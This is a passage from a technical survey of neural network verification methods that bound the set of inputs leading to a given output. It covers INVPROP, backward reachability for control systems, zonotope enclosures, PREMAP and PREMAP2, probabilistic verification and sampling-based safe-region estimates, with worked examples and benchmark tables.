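(minimum of cᵀx over the pre-image) ≥ (minimum of cᵀx + γ(t − f(x)) over the domain).

This holds because t − f(x) is zero or negative for every x in the pre-image, so adding γ(t − f(x)) cannot raise the value. Minimising over the whole domain instead of the pre-image cannot raise it either. The right-hand side no longer has an output constraint. The network's output appears only in the objective, and forward verifiers can already bound that by working back through the layers.

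The multiplier γ thus carries the output constraint backwards by setting the weight of f(x) at the output, which each layer turns into weights for the layer before. When γ = 0, the constraint disappears, leaving ordinary forward verification.

In the example network with the target y ≥ 1.5, we want to minimise x1. Replacing f with its upper bound x1 + 2 gives

x1 + γ(1.5 − x1 − 2) = (1 − γ)x1 − 0.5γ.

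On the square, the minimum of this expression is −1 for γ = 0, −0.75 for γ = 0.5, −0.5 for γ = 1 and −2 for γ = 2. All four are correct lower bounds on x1, and the best is the −0.5 found before. The bound remains correct even when a bad choice of γ makes it loose. INVPROP can therefore search for good values of γ and of the slopes α by gradient ascent, with the same software and graphics processors used to train networks. If the target has several inequalities, each gets its own multiplier.

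### Why every layer needs tightening, more than once

In forward verification, a neuron's range depends only on the layers before it, so one pass from the input to the output computes all ranges. Once there is a constraint on the output, a neuron's range also depends on the layers after it.

Kotha and colleagues illustrate this with the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), where x lies between −2 and 2 and the output must lie between 1 and 1.02. The constraint on x alone allows the first neuron's input to be anything from −2 to 2. The output constraint alone, ignoring the link between the two neurons, allows anything up to 1.02. Both together allow only values from 0 to 0.01, because the output is below 1 when x is negative and equals 2x + 1 otherwise.

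Linear bounds approach the exact range in a few rounds. The first round finds that x lies between −1.2 and 0.01. The input of the second neuron, x + 1, must then lie between −0.2 and 1.01, and using these ranges in the second round raises the lower limit for x from −1.2 to −0.014. Now x + 1 is certainly positive, so the second neuron needs no relaxation, and the third round raises the lower limit for x to −0.004. The limits converge to the exact range because the second neuron is stable and the relaxation gap at the other neuron shrinks to zero.

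INVPROP does the same in deep networks. It works from the last hidden layer towards the input, computing a new range for every neuron, and repeats this pass until the bounds on cᵀx stop improving. All directions c can share the final ranges, so adding a half-space takes little extra computation.

According to Kotha and colleagues, this repetition makes the work grow with the square of the number of layers, whereas in ordinary forward verification it grows linearly. For deep networks, they suggest using the output constraint only for the layers close to the output.

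### Backward reachability for controlled systems

The main use of these enclosures so far is in control. Consider a vehicle whose state x_t contains, for example, its position and velocity at time t. A network π reads the state and chooses a control u_t = π(x_t), such as an acceleration. If the vehicle's motion is linear, the next state is

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + c,

where A, B and c are known. The vehicle and the network together form a single function from one state to the next. The pre-image of a target set under this function contains all states from which the vehicle reaches the target in one step, and Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, call it the backprojection set. Applying the function T times gives the set for T steps.

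To prove that the vehicle avoids an obstacle, one over-approximates the backprojection set for each number of steps up to T and checks that no starting state lies in any of these over-approximations. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) earlier gave a formula for backprojection sets, but it produces under-approximations, which are not enough to prove avoidance.

A relaxation of the network needs a bounded domain, and the range of all physically possible states is often very large. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), a forerunner of Rober and colleagues' paper, finds a smaller one in three steps:

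1. Ignore the network and find a box around all states from which *some* permitted control would lead to the target. Rober and colleagues call the set of these states the backreachable set. It contains the backprojection set, because the network's own control is one of the permitted ones.
2. Compute linear lower and upper bounds for the network on this box.
3. Find the smallest box around the states from which some control between these bounds leads to the target.

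The first and last steps each require two linear programs per state coordinate. The earlier paper's basic algorithm, BReach-LP, repeats the three steps for every time step, and a second algorithm, ReBReach-LP, solves more linear programs to tighten the resulting boxes.

Rober and colleagues show a case where backward analysis succeeds and forward analysis fails. A robot starts to the left of an obstacle, and its network steers it above or below the obstacle depending on its starting position. A forward method that uses one convex set per time step has to cover both routes and everything between them, including the obstacle, so it cannot prove that the robot is safe. The backward enclosures stay close to the obstacle and do not touch the starting set, which proves safety. Computing them took 2.0 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the forward sets.

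For a nonlinear version of the robot, the enclosures revealed a fault in the controller. The enclosures extended far to the right of the obstacle, where the robot was supposed to drive away from it. The network output the robot's heading as an angle between 0 and 2π, both of which mean "right". It had learned to output values near 0 just above the horizontal axis and values near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere in between it must output π, which means "left" and sends the robot into the obstacle. Rober and colleagues confirmed this by simulating the robot from states in the first enclosure. The proof of safety still held for the starting set because that set was on the other side of the obstacle.

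Looking back over many time steps makes the enclosures looser, because each step starts from an enclosure that is already too large. Rober and colleagues reduce this effect by including the constraints of all intermediate steps in each linear program. Everett and colleagues repeatedly relax the network on the shrinking domain and keep the half-spaces instead of drawing a new box around them. They report bounds up to 371 times tighter than earlier work, computed in about 0.3 seconds. However, each refinement adds inequalities, which all carry over to the next time step. With ten refinements per step, the maximum number of inequalities grows roughly tenfold with every step.

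### What INVPROP achieved

Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with ReBReach-LP on a double integrator, a standard test system in which the network controls the acceleration of an object on a line. Each method had to enclose the pre-image, ten steps back, of a small obstacle in the plane of positions and velocities. Ten copies of the controlled system form a network with 21 layers.

| | ReBReach-LP | INVPROP |
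|---|---|---|
| Approximation ratio after ten steps | 4,021.47 | 1.46 |
| Time in seconds | 42.9 | 17.9 |

Unlike INVPROP, ReBReach-LP split the input domain. The ratios are estimates because Kotha and colleagues measured the volumes with a million random samples.

The two methods also use different shapes. INVPROP used 40 half-spaces at evenly spaced angles, while ReBReach-LP produces boxes, which fit a narrow, slanted pre-image badly. But the shape probably explains only a small part of the difference, because repeated tightening shrank the volume of INVPROP's own enclosure by four orders of magnitude and the ranges in one hidden layer by two orders.

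Kotha and colleagues did not compare INVPROP with Everett and colleagues' program on this task, because that program became numerically unstable over ten steps. They mention preliminary experiments in which INVPROP gave tighter bounds.

The second system was a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose state has six coordinates. The task was to bound the positions from which it would hit an obstacle in one step. Kotha and colleagues report that INVPROP found a box 257 times smaller than the best one from ReBReach-LP, which had divided the domain into 15,625 parts. INVPROP took 214 seconds and ReBReach-LP took 662. The speed is less impressive than the tightness, since Rober and colleagues had already proved in 28 seconds that this drone avoids the obstacle, using a looser enclosure and dividing the domain only where it mattered.

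The experiment with the largest network (167,000 neurons) tested whether small changes to an image can mislead an object detector. This is forward verification, not pre-image computation, but it has an implicit output constraint. As in Thrun's proofs of rules, one can assume the opposite of the desired result, that some changed image gets a wrong answer, and use this assumption to tighten the ranges of the neurons.

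Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN, a leading forward verifier, and applied it only to the last two hidden layers. Of the 464 questions in the benchmark, 348 were easy enough to need no tightening. Of the other 116, α,β-CROWN alone proved 48 within five minutes each, and with INVPROP it proved 6 more. On four smaller networks for handwritten digits, INVPROP raised the number of proofs from 149 to 154 out of 200.

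So the very large improvements come from pre-image computations with two or six inputs. An experiment on recognising unfamiliar inputs also had two. The result for 167,000 neurons shows that output constraints can help a forward verifier with a big network, but not that INVPROP can tightly enclose a pre-image in the space of all images. When there are many inputs, Kotha and colleagues expect the method to work best with boxes and to struggle with more complicated shapes. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* says that methods of this kind scale poorly and are unsuitable for measuring how much of the domain leads to the target.

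### Zonotopes and other recent enclosures

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, compute all half-spaces at once using zonotopes. A zonotope is the set

{c + Gβ : every coordinate of β lies between −1 and 1},

where c is its centre and G is a matrix. The possible values of β form a cube, often with many dimensions, and the zonotope is the cube's image, or "shadow", in a space with fewer dimensions. An affine layer changes c and G but leaves the cube alone. A ReLU layer replaces each unstable neuron with a straight line plus an error term, and each error term adds one coordinate to β.

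The coordinates of β that describe the input therefore also appear in the description of the output, and a constraint on the output becomes a constraint on the input. In the example network, β1 = x1 and β2 = x2. Each ReLU becomes z/2 + 1/2 + e/2, where the error e lies between −1 and 1, and the output is

y = x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2.

If y ≥ 1.5, then x1 ≥ 0.5 − e1/2 − e2/2. The errors are unknown, so we allow for the worst case, where both are 1. This gives x1 ≥ −0.5, the same half-space as before.

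For the target y ≤ 1, however, the worst case gives only x1 ≤ 1, which excludes no inputs, whereas the lines αz gave the exact pre-image. A zonotope requires lines of the same slope above and below the graph of ReLU, so the lower line cannot be adjusted to the target.

In return, the method consists entirely of matrix operations, and a graphics processor can handle many domains at once. After adding the new constraints, Koller and colleagues draw a box around the remaining inputs and repeat the process from that box. They approximate the box because computing the tightest one takes two linear programs per coordinate. On 45 questions about the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, the tightest boxes took 823 seconds per question and the approximate ones took 1 second. The verifier had to split the problem into almost the same number of parts either way, averaging 277.0 with the tightest boxes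 and 277.6 with the approximate ones.

Koller and colleagues use their enclosures to speed up forward verification by discarding inputs known to be safe. On the full ACAS Xu benchmark, this reduced the average number of parts from 1,611 to 652. The average time did not fall, because these networks have only five inputs and splitting alone is fast. The method helped more on networks with many inputs. On a benchmark of image classifiers, the share of questions answered rose from 40 to 81 per cent, although all the additional answers were counterexamples rather than proofs.

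The paper notes that the method can also enclose pre-images but does not report how tight these enclosures are, so it is an open question whether they are tighter than INVPROP's.

Albool and Shoukry enclose the pre-image of Bernstein networks, which use polynomials as activation functions. Their method starts from the output constraint and works back layer by layer towards the input, shrinking each layer's range. It can pull a range back through an activation function only for neurons that pass a certain test, and it leaves the others unchanged. Finally, it uses a linear lower bound on the output to shrink the input region. Albool and Shoukry prove that the method never removes a point of the pre-image, so if a range becomes empty, the region contains no pre-image points.

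Koller and colleagues' method covers networks made of affine layers and activation functions that act on each neuron separately. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply the outputs of neurons with one another, so the method would need an enclosure for products to handle them. Everett and colleagues' approach is more general in principle, since it allows any operation that has linear lower and upper bounds. But they demonstrated it on small control systems, and a valid relaxation of a transformer could still be too loose to exclude any inputs.

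## Filling the pre-image from the inside

An enclosure shows which inputs cannot lead to the target. To prove that particular inputs do lead to it, we need a set inside the pre-image. Linear relaxation can also provide this set, using a lower bound on the network instead of an upper bound.

### A polytope inside the pre-image

Suppose the target is y ≥ t, and aᵀx + b is a lower bound on f(x) for every x in the domain. If aᵀx + b ≥ t, then f(x) ≥ t too, so the inputs in the domain that meet the first condition form a polytope inside the pre-image. If the target consists of several inequalities, each gets its own lower bound, and the polytope contains the inputs for which every bound meets its threshold.

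Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the parking network, which assigns each point of a square with side 2 to one of four spaces. The border between spaces 1 and 2 should run along x1 = 1. Their lower bound on the score of space 1 minus the score of space 2 is −4.12x1 + x2 + 2.98. Space 1 must score higher wherever this bound is positive, which is up to x1 = 0.72 at x2 = 0 and up to x1 = 0.97 at x2 = 1. The upper bound rules out space 1 only beyond x1 = 1.24 and x1 = 1.16 for the same values of x2, so the network's border lies between the two lines.

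For the example network, the lower lines αz give

f(x1, x2) ≥ α1(x1 + x2) + α2(x1 − x2).

With both slopes equal to 1, the right-hand side is 2x1. For the target y ≥ 1, this gives the polytope x1 ≥ 1/2, which has an area of 1. The pre-image has an area of 1.25, so the approximation ratio is 0.8. If both slopes are 1/2 instead, the right-hand side is x1, which reaches 1 only on the right edge of the square, so the polytope has no area.

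For under-approximation, the same relaxation is exact for y ≥ 1 and useless for y ≤ 1, the reverse of the result for over-approximation. An under-approximation for y ≤ 1 needs the upper bound x1 + 2, which is at most 1 only on the left edge of the square.

The polytope x1 ≥ 1/2 fills a quarter of the square, which proves that at least 25 per cent of the inputs produce an output of at least 1. An over-approximation could not prove this, because the whole square is a correct over-approximation of any pre-image, even an empty one.

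To certify a larger share, we split the domain by the sign of x1 + x2. Where x1 + x2 is positive, the first neuron's output is exactly x1 + x2. The best lower bound is still 2x1, and the polytope in this half has an area of 0.875. Where x1 + x2 is negative, the first neuron's output is 0, so f is at least x1 − x2. The condition x1 − x2 ≥ 1 gives a triangle with an area of 0.25, which is the whole pre-image in this half. The two polytopes miss only the triangle with corners (0, 1), (1/2, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), which we can add by also splitting by the sign of x1 − x2.

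The splits also tighten the over-approximation. After the first split, the upper bounds give 3x1 + x2 ≥ 0 in one half and x1 ≥ x2 in the other.

| Splits | Area inside | Inner ratio | Certified share of the square | Area of the enclosure | Outer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.8 | 25% | 4 | 3.2 |
| sign of x1 + x2 | 1.125 | 0.9 | 28.1% | 2.67 | 2.13 |
| both signs | 1.25 | 1 | 31.25% | 1.25 | 1 |

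### How PREMAP chooses its bounds and splits

In a larger network, nobody can see which split will help. PREMAP, Zhang and colleagues' program, makes these choices automatically:

1. Compute linear lower bounds on the domain, and adjust the slopes α so that the polytope becomes as large as possible.
2. Estimate how much of the pre-image the polytope misses in each subdomain, and pick the subdomain with the largest gap.
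3. Split this subdomain in two, either by an input coordinate or by the sign of an unstable neuron.
4. Compute a new polytope for each half, and replace the old one with these two.
5. Stop when the estimated approximation ratio reaches a target such as 0.9, or after a fixed number of rounds. Otherwise return to step 2.

For an over-approximation, the program uses upper bounds, makes the polytopes as small as possible and stops at a ratio such as 1.1.

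Forward verifiers also adjust α, but to make the guaranteed minimum of the output as high as possible. In the example network, α1 = α2 = 0 does this best, giving the exact minimum, 0. But the lower bound is then 0 everywhere, so it can't show that any input meets the target y ≥ 1. Setting both slopes to 1 lowers the guaranteed minimum to −2 but gives the polytope with an area of 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore maximise the polytope's volume directly.

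To estimate the volume, PREMAP draws random points from the subdomain and counts those inside the polytope. A count changes in jumps, so gradient methods cannot improve it. The program replaces it with a smooth score. If g1, …, gK are the lower bounds for the K target inequalities, written so that a point is inside when all of them are at least 0, the score of a point is

σ(−log(exp(−g1) + … + exp(−gK))), with σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

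The logarithm approximates the smallest of the bounds, and σ turns it into a number near 1 for points well inside the polytope and near 0 for points far outside.

PREMAP also uses a smooth score to choose which input to cut. It tries cutting each coordinate's interval in the middle, computes polytopes for both halves and keeps the cut with the best score. Volume alone can be a poor measure of a cut's value. In the example network, cutting x1 or x2 at 0 leaves the area at 1, although three cuts (at x1 = 0, then at x1 = 1/2, then at x2 = 0 between them) yield the exact pre-image. In larger networks, the first polytopes are often empty, so volume can't distinguish between cuts. The smooth score also rewards cuts that bring the bounds closer to the sampled points. For under-approximations of three control networks, it reduced the number of polytopes by 44 per cent on average and the time by 51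 per cent.

When splitting by neurons, PREMAP picks the unstable neuron whose sign divides the sampled points most evenly. The neuron's sign is fixed in each half, so it no longer needs a relaxation, and the sign can also improve the bounds on the rest of the network. In the half where the neuron's input z is at most 0, βz is never positive for β ≥ 0, so adding it to a lower bound gives another correct lower bound. PREMAP adjusts β together with α, much as INVPROP adjusts its multiplier γ. On one handwritten-digit task, adding βz raised the ratio from 0.165 to 0.751. For over-approximations it made almost no difference, because the best β was nearly always close to 0.

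The subdomains do not overlap and each polytope lies inside its part of the pre-image, so stopping the program at any time still leaves a valid under-approximation. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a split never reduces the covered volume, provided that randomness in optimising the slopes does not interfere.

The paper also compares PREMAP with INVPROP. For the small parking network, it adapts the original INVPROP to produce under-approximations by enclosing the complement of each output constraint, and the two programs performed about equally well. For larger control networks, it uses an updated version of INVPROP that supports under-approximations directly. On a network that steers an aircraft into formation with a leader, this version reached an inner ratio of 0.44 in 361 seconds, while PREMAP reached 0.77 in 13 seconds. The difference comes largely from the choice of splits, and the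 paper suggests combining PREMAP's splits with INVPROP's tighter bounds.

### Proved containment, estimated volume

PREMAP uses random points to help choose slopes and splits, but its bounds are correct whichever points it draws. A poor sample makes the polytopes smaller than necessary, but they still lie inside the pre-image.

Splitting by a neuron in a later layer is harder because the inputs that switch it on form a region with a bent boundary, which is not a polytope. Zhang and colleagues replace this boundary with a flat one that lies between a linear lower and a linear upper bound on the neuron's input, and use it for both halves. The resulting polytopes do not overlap, but an input on the "off" side may still switch the neuron on, and the bounds for that side do not cover this case. Two flat boundaries would be safe if the "on" piece contained only inputs where the lower bound is at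 least 0, and the "off" piece only inputs where the upper bound is at most 0. This would leave the strip between them uncovered. PREMAP2, the successor by Björklund and colleagues, defines each half by the actual sign of the neuron's input. This preserves the containment, but the pieces are no longer polytopes in general.

The approximation ratio is less certain than the containment, because it compares two volumes that the program only estimates. A reported ratio of 1 means that the polytopes contained every sampled point of the pre-image. In one test, Zhang and colleagues allowed every pixel of a digit image to change by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN could not determine within its 300-second time limit whether the label ever changes. PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that covered an estimated 100 per cent of the domain. This doesn't prove that the label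 never changes, because sampling could have missed a small region of images with a wrong label.

PREMAP is more informative than α,β-CROWN when a property is false. For a cart-pole controller that does not choose the desired action everywhere in a given box, α,β-CROWN reported only that the property was false. PREMAP returned two polytopes in which the controller always chooses this action, and together they covered about 95 per cent of the pre-image.

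Sampling error matters most when the claim to be proved is about volume. To prove that at least a given share of a box leads to the target, Zhang and colleagues enlarge the under-approximation until it fills that share. If the program splits every unstable neuron before then, the approximation is the exact pre-image, and a share below the threshold refutes the claim. If the program reaches its limit on rounds first, it returns "unknown".

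The published algorithm compares an estimated volume with the threshold, but its soundness proof assumes the exact volume. To close this gap, one can calculate the exact volume of each polytope once the estimate is high enough, and refine further if the total falls short. The total is the sum of the volumes because the polytopes do not overlap. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, though, and is practical only with few inputs.

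Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on three networks with a threshold of 90 per cent. In the aircraft scenario, the pilot's own plane climbs while another plane below it descends, so the correct advice is "clear of conflict". The certified share was 90.8 per cent after 5.6 seconds. It was 90.0 per cent for both a cart-pole controller that should push left, after 12 seconds, and a lunar lander that should fire its main engine, after 429 seconds. These last two results are so close to the threshold that a small error in the volume could change whether they meet it.

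*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) divides the input space into boxes, which avoids having to estimate volumes. Björklund and colleagues call this method ProbSpec. If bounds on the network's output prove that every input in a box leads to the target, the box counts towards the certified share. If they prove that none does, the program discards the box, and it splits the undecided boxes further. With uniformly distributed inputs, the probability of a box is its share of the volume, so the resulting lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the target hold with certainty. Boetius and colleagues report an average of 21 seconds on a robustness study of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program.

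The volume of a box is easy to compute, but boxes fit slanted borders badly. In the example network, the lower bound 2x1 certifies the box with x1 ≥ 1/2 at once. The rest of the pre-image consists of two triangles with diagonal edges. Covering them takes ever smaller boxes, so the certified share approaches 31.25 per cent without reaching it.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

With few inputs, cutting an input usually works better than splitting a neuron. One cut narrows the ranges of many neurons and can make several of them stable at once, whereas a neuron split is only certain to fix one. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on small input boxes, with a target ratio of 0.75:

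| Network | Polytopes, input splits | Polytopes, neuron splits | Time, input splits | Time, neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (4 inputs) | 3 | 106 | 4.2 s | 12.6 s |
| Lunar lander (8 inputs) | 36 | 134 | 35.1 s | 14.2 s |
| Formation flight (8 inputs) | 2 | 226 | 3.6 s | 34.9 s |

For the lunar lander, input splitting needed fewer polytopes but more time, because the program tries every coordinate before each cut.

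This advantage disappears with images. A digit image has 784 pixels, and cutting each pixel's range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. A single cut also achieves little, because each neuron in the first layer adds up hundreds of pixels and halving the range of one barely changes the sum. Trying all 784 cuts before choosing one can exceed the memory of a graphics processor. Neuron splitting avoids these problems because the number of possible splits depends on how many neurons are unstable, and there may be few around a single image.

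Zhang and colleagues tested neuron splitting on the digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons. They allowed all pixels to change slightly and asked for an under-approximation of the images that keep the correct label:

| Largest change per pixel | Polytopes | Inner ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 1.00 | 3 s |
| 0.07 | 40 | 0.76 | 29 s |
| 0.08 | 290 | 0.75 | 218 s |
| 0.09 | 563 | 0.75 | 366 s |

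From the first row to the last, the permitted change grows by half and the number of polytopes grows almost 300-fold. Even the largest domain contains only images that look much like the original.

They also let a small patch of the image take any values from 0 to 1. With a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the centre, the ratio reached 1 after 3 seconds, but with 4 × 4 pixels it was only 0.43 after 514 seconds. In the corner, where the pixels matter less, the program handled a patch of 7 × 7 pixels in 6 seconds but reached only 0.21 with 8 × 7. The difficulty thus depends on how many neurons the free pixels can switch on or off, and adding a few pixels can make the problem intractable.

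### PREMAP2: better splits for larger networks

In PREMAP2, Björklund and colleagues kept PREMAP's basic procedure but changed how it chooses and processes splits. How evenly a split divides the sampled points is a poor predictor of how much it will tighten the bounds. PREMAP2 therefore scores each neuron by several measures of how far its relaxation departs from the true ReLU and how strongly this error affects the output. After a split, it also updates the ranges of the inputs and the other neurons, including those in earlier layers.

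The original program draws all its sample points at the start. After ten even splits, a subdomain has only about a thousandth of them left, too few for a reliable estimate. PREMAP2 draws new points when a subdomain has too few. It also skips subdomains in which no sampled point belongs to the pre-image. If the samples missed part of the pre-image, an under-approximation stays correct and only becomes a little smaller. An over-approximation stays correct only if it includes every skipped subdomain in full.

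Björklund and colleagues switched off the improvements one at a time and found that the new way of choosing neurons helped most, followed by the shortcuts. The updated ranges helped little because they take time to compute, especially in convolutional networks.

In a comparison on five control networks, both programs were set to split neurons and given ten minutes. The target ratio was 0.9 for the first two networks and 0.75 for the other three.

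| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | PREMAP, inner ratio | PREMAP2, inner ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 20 | 0.92 after 0.9 s | 1.00 after 0.2 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 4 | 21 | 0.91 after 3.9 s | 0.96 after 0.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 128 | 0.27 after 600 s | 0.78 after 21 s |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 128 | 0.49 after 600 s | 0.75 after 30 s |
| Formation flight | 8 | 512 | 0.00 after 600 s | 0.47 after 596 s |

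The table shows that PREMAP2 splits neurons much more effectively than the original PREMAP, but it makes the progress on these networks look larger than it is. With input splitting, the original PREMAP had already reached a ratio of 0.755 for the cart-pole in 31 seconds and 0.751 for formation flight in 183 seconds, on the same input boxes but different hardware. On the formation-flight network, the original PREMAP with input splitting does better than PREMAP2 with neuron splitting.

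The improvement matters more for images, where input splitting is not a practical alternative. Björklund and colleagues used 32 × 32 pixel photographs of traffic signs, with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 inputs. One classifier had three fully connected layers of 300 neurons. The other was convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters all over the image. It had fewer weights but about 33,700 ReLU neurons, 28,800 of them in the first layer. In each test, a rectangular patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours, and the program had ten minutes to find an under-approximation with a ratio of 0.9. The original PREMAP did not support convolutional networks, so Björklund and colleagues added that support for the comparison.

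| | Fully connected, all tests | Fully connected, hard tests | Convolutional, all tests | Convolutional, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 50% | 32% | 36% | 30% |
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 79% | 70% | 68% |
| ProbSpec | 29% | 4% | 13% | 5% |

The percentages show the share of tests each program completed, and a test counts as hard if at least one of the three programs needed a split. ProbSpec solved almost none of the hard tests because it splits only inputs. Over-approximation was much easier, and every program completed at least 85 per cent of those tests. Most patches leave the label unchanged, so the pre-image often fills nearly the whole domain, which makes the domain itself a good enough over-approximation.

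These networks are far larger than any for which an exact method has computed a pre-image, but the pre-images are restricted to very small domains. A patch lets between 27 and 108 of the 3,072 inputs vary and fixes the rest at their values in one photograph. The result therefore describes only how the classifier responds to patches in one place on one image, not the full set of images it classifies as a stop sign.

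A certified share of 90 per cent is less reassuring for security than it might seem, because it refers to patches whose colours are chosen uniformly at random, and nearly all of these look like noise. Graffiti, shadows and reflections together make up a negligible share of the possible patches. An attacker would choose the patch deliberately, possibly from the remaining 10 per cent. PREMAP2 can give some inputs more weight than others, and Björklund and colleagues use this to favour patches about as bright as the rest of a dark photograph. They also model a sunbeam on a stop sign by restricting the domain so that pixels in a triangle can become brighter but not darker. PREMAP2 can also show where on an image patches matter most.

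### A fairness test with two programs

Weights also allow statements about people, whose characteristics are not uniformly distributed. Boetius and colleagues use the example of demographic parity, a fairness criterion that compares how often a network makes a favourable decision for two groups. The rate for the disadvantaged group, divided by the rate for the advantaged group, must be at least some limit, often 0.8. Proving that a network meets this criterion requires a lower bound on the disadvantaged group's rate and an upper bound on the advantaged group's rate, while proving a violation requires the opposite bounds.

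Björklund and colleagues repeated one of Boetius and colleagues' tests, in which networks predict whether a person has a high income from inputs that exclude the person's sex. A statistical model supplies the distribution of these inputs for women and for men. One network has three inputs and two hidden neurons, and the other has five inputs and hidden layers of ten and five neurons.

| | Women, high income predicted | Men, high income predicted | Time per group |
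|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, PREMAP2 | 0.584 | 0.695 | under 1 s |
| Small network, ProbSpec | 0.564 to 0.574 | 0.678 to 0.688 | 1.2 s |
| Larger network, PREMAP2 | 0.511 to 0.532 | 0.669 to 0.685 | about 35 s |
| Larger network, ProbSpec | 0.464 to 0.554 | 0.633 to 0.708 | 600 s (limit) |

For the small network, PREMAP2 splits both neurons and so finds the exact pre-image, which lets it give one number instead of a range. Yet both of its numbers lie outside the ranges that ProbSpec proves. If the two programs used the same distribution, PREMAP2's numbers must be slightly wrong. PREMAP2 still has to estimate the probability of the exact pre-image, and its estimates varied by about 0.02 between runs. It uses uniform samples, and for men, 100 of these were only about as useful as 7 samples drawn from the distribution itself.

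For the larger network, PREMAP2's ranges are much narrower. Björklund and colleagues conclude that the network violates parity when the difference between the groups is limited to 0.15. The averages in their table do not quite support this, because they allow a difference as small as 0.669 − 0.532 = 0.137. The ratio between the groups is at most 0.532/0.669 = 0.795, just below the common minimum of 0.8, but the sampling error is larger than this margin. ProbSpec's ranges are too wide to show whether the network violates parity under either definition.

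PREMAP2 can report how uncertain its volumes are. It repeatedly draws new sets from its existing samples, recalculates the volumes for each set and gives the range that contains most of the results. With 2,000 samples, this range was less than one percentage point wide in most of the image tests. The range is a statistical estimate, unlike ProbSpec's bounds, which are proven.

### Recognising outliers from both sides

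Some classifiers have an additional output for inputs that resemble none of the training classes. Kotha and colleagues used INVPROP to enclose the set of inputs that such a network accepts as normal. The network will reject any input outside the enclosure as an outlier, but it may accept or reject an input inside it.

Björklund and colleagues added an under-approximation for the same network, which has two inputs and two hidden layers of 200 neurons. Inputs inside the under-approximation are certain to be accepted, so only those between the two approximations remain undecided. On an ordinary processor, PREMAP2 took 6.9 seconds to find an under-approximation with a ratio of 0.9 and 2.9 seconds to find an over-approximation with a ratio of 1.1. INVPROP needed 12 seconds on a graphics processor to find an over-approximation with a ratio of 1.14.

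For a single input, running the network is simpler and always gives a decision. The two approximations are useful for a range of inputs, such as all values compatible with an inaccurate sensor reading, because they can certify that the network makes the same decision for every input in the range. They can't certify that accepted inputs resemble the training data, which depends on how well the network learned to recognize such inputs.

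## Sampling instead of proof

To find out how much of the square leads to an output of at least 1 in the example network, one can simply try random points. With 2,000 points, the share that reaches the target estimates the true 31.25 per cent with a standard error of

√(0.3125 × 0.6875 / 2000) ≈ 0.0104,

or about one percentage point. Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo estimate. The formula contains neither the number of inputs nor the number of neurons, and for any other network and target the standard error with 2,000 points is at most 1.1 percentage points.

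The result is a single number that doesn't describe any region leading to the target, and if the pre-image is very small, the sample may miss it altogether. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) gives an example of a network with three inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, whose output was supposed to be positive everywhere. A million random inputs contained no violation, but an exact method found that 0.00012 per cent of the domain violates the property. At this rate, a million random points contain 1.2 violations on average, and about 30 per cent of such samples contain none. A million points without a violation only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 0.0003 per cent, which is true here.

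Sampling can also reduce the amount of exact counting needed. CountingProVe, the method of *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), repeatedly cuts the domain in two, using sampled violations to place each cut so that both halves contain about the same number of violations. After s cuts, it measures the violations in one remaining part exactly and multiplies the result by 2ˢ. The method returns only a number, and because the halves balance only on average, that number is a lower bound that holds with a stated confidence. For one ACAS Xu collision avoidance network, an exact program took almost nine hours to find a violation rate of 1.43 per cent. CountingProVe took two hours to show, with more than 99 per cent confidence, that the rate is at least 1.32 per cent.

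### The tolerance rule

To get regions, we can test one box at a time. Suppose that a share p of a box leads to the target. Then n random points from the box all lead to it with probability pⁿ. If we accept the box only when all n points pass, a box with p below R has a chance of less than Rⁿ of being accepted. This chance is at most δ once

n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 687.3, so 688 points are enough for any number of inputs. The rule follows from a result on tolerance limits that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942.

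A confidence of 99.9 per cent (δ = 0.001) means that the test accepts a bad box with probability at most 0.1 per cent. The probability that an accepted box is bad can be much higher. If a program tests 10,000 boxes that all fall short of R, it may accept about ten, and all ten are bad.

The accepted boxes also lack the containment that earlier sections relied on. In the example network with the target y ≥ 1, the box where x1 is at least 0.499 is not inside the pre-image, because the input (0.499, 0) gives 0.998. Only 0.1 per cent of the box lies outside the pre-image, so 688 random points from the box all meet the target about half of the time. A collection of accepted boxes is therefore neither an under-approximation nor an over-approximation, although nearly all of its volume is in the pre-image.

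### Letting decision trees propose the boxes

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) finds candidate boxes for this rule by repeatedly cutting the domain. Its program, ε-ProVe, starts with the whole domain as a single box and draws 3,500 points from it. If all the points are safe, the program accepts the box as safe, and if none are, it records the box as unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and tests each part with new points, until the boxes become too small.

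For two small networks with two inputs, ε-ProVe took less than half a second, whereas exact counts took more than three hours. In one case, the safe boxes covered 78.5 per cent of the domain, compared with an exact figure of 79.1 per cent. For a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, the program found 545 boxes in a minute. They covered 64.7 per cent of the domain, while a Monte Carlo estimate put the whole safe set at 67.6 per cent.

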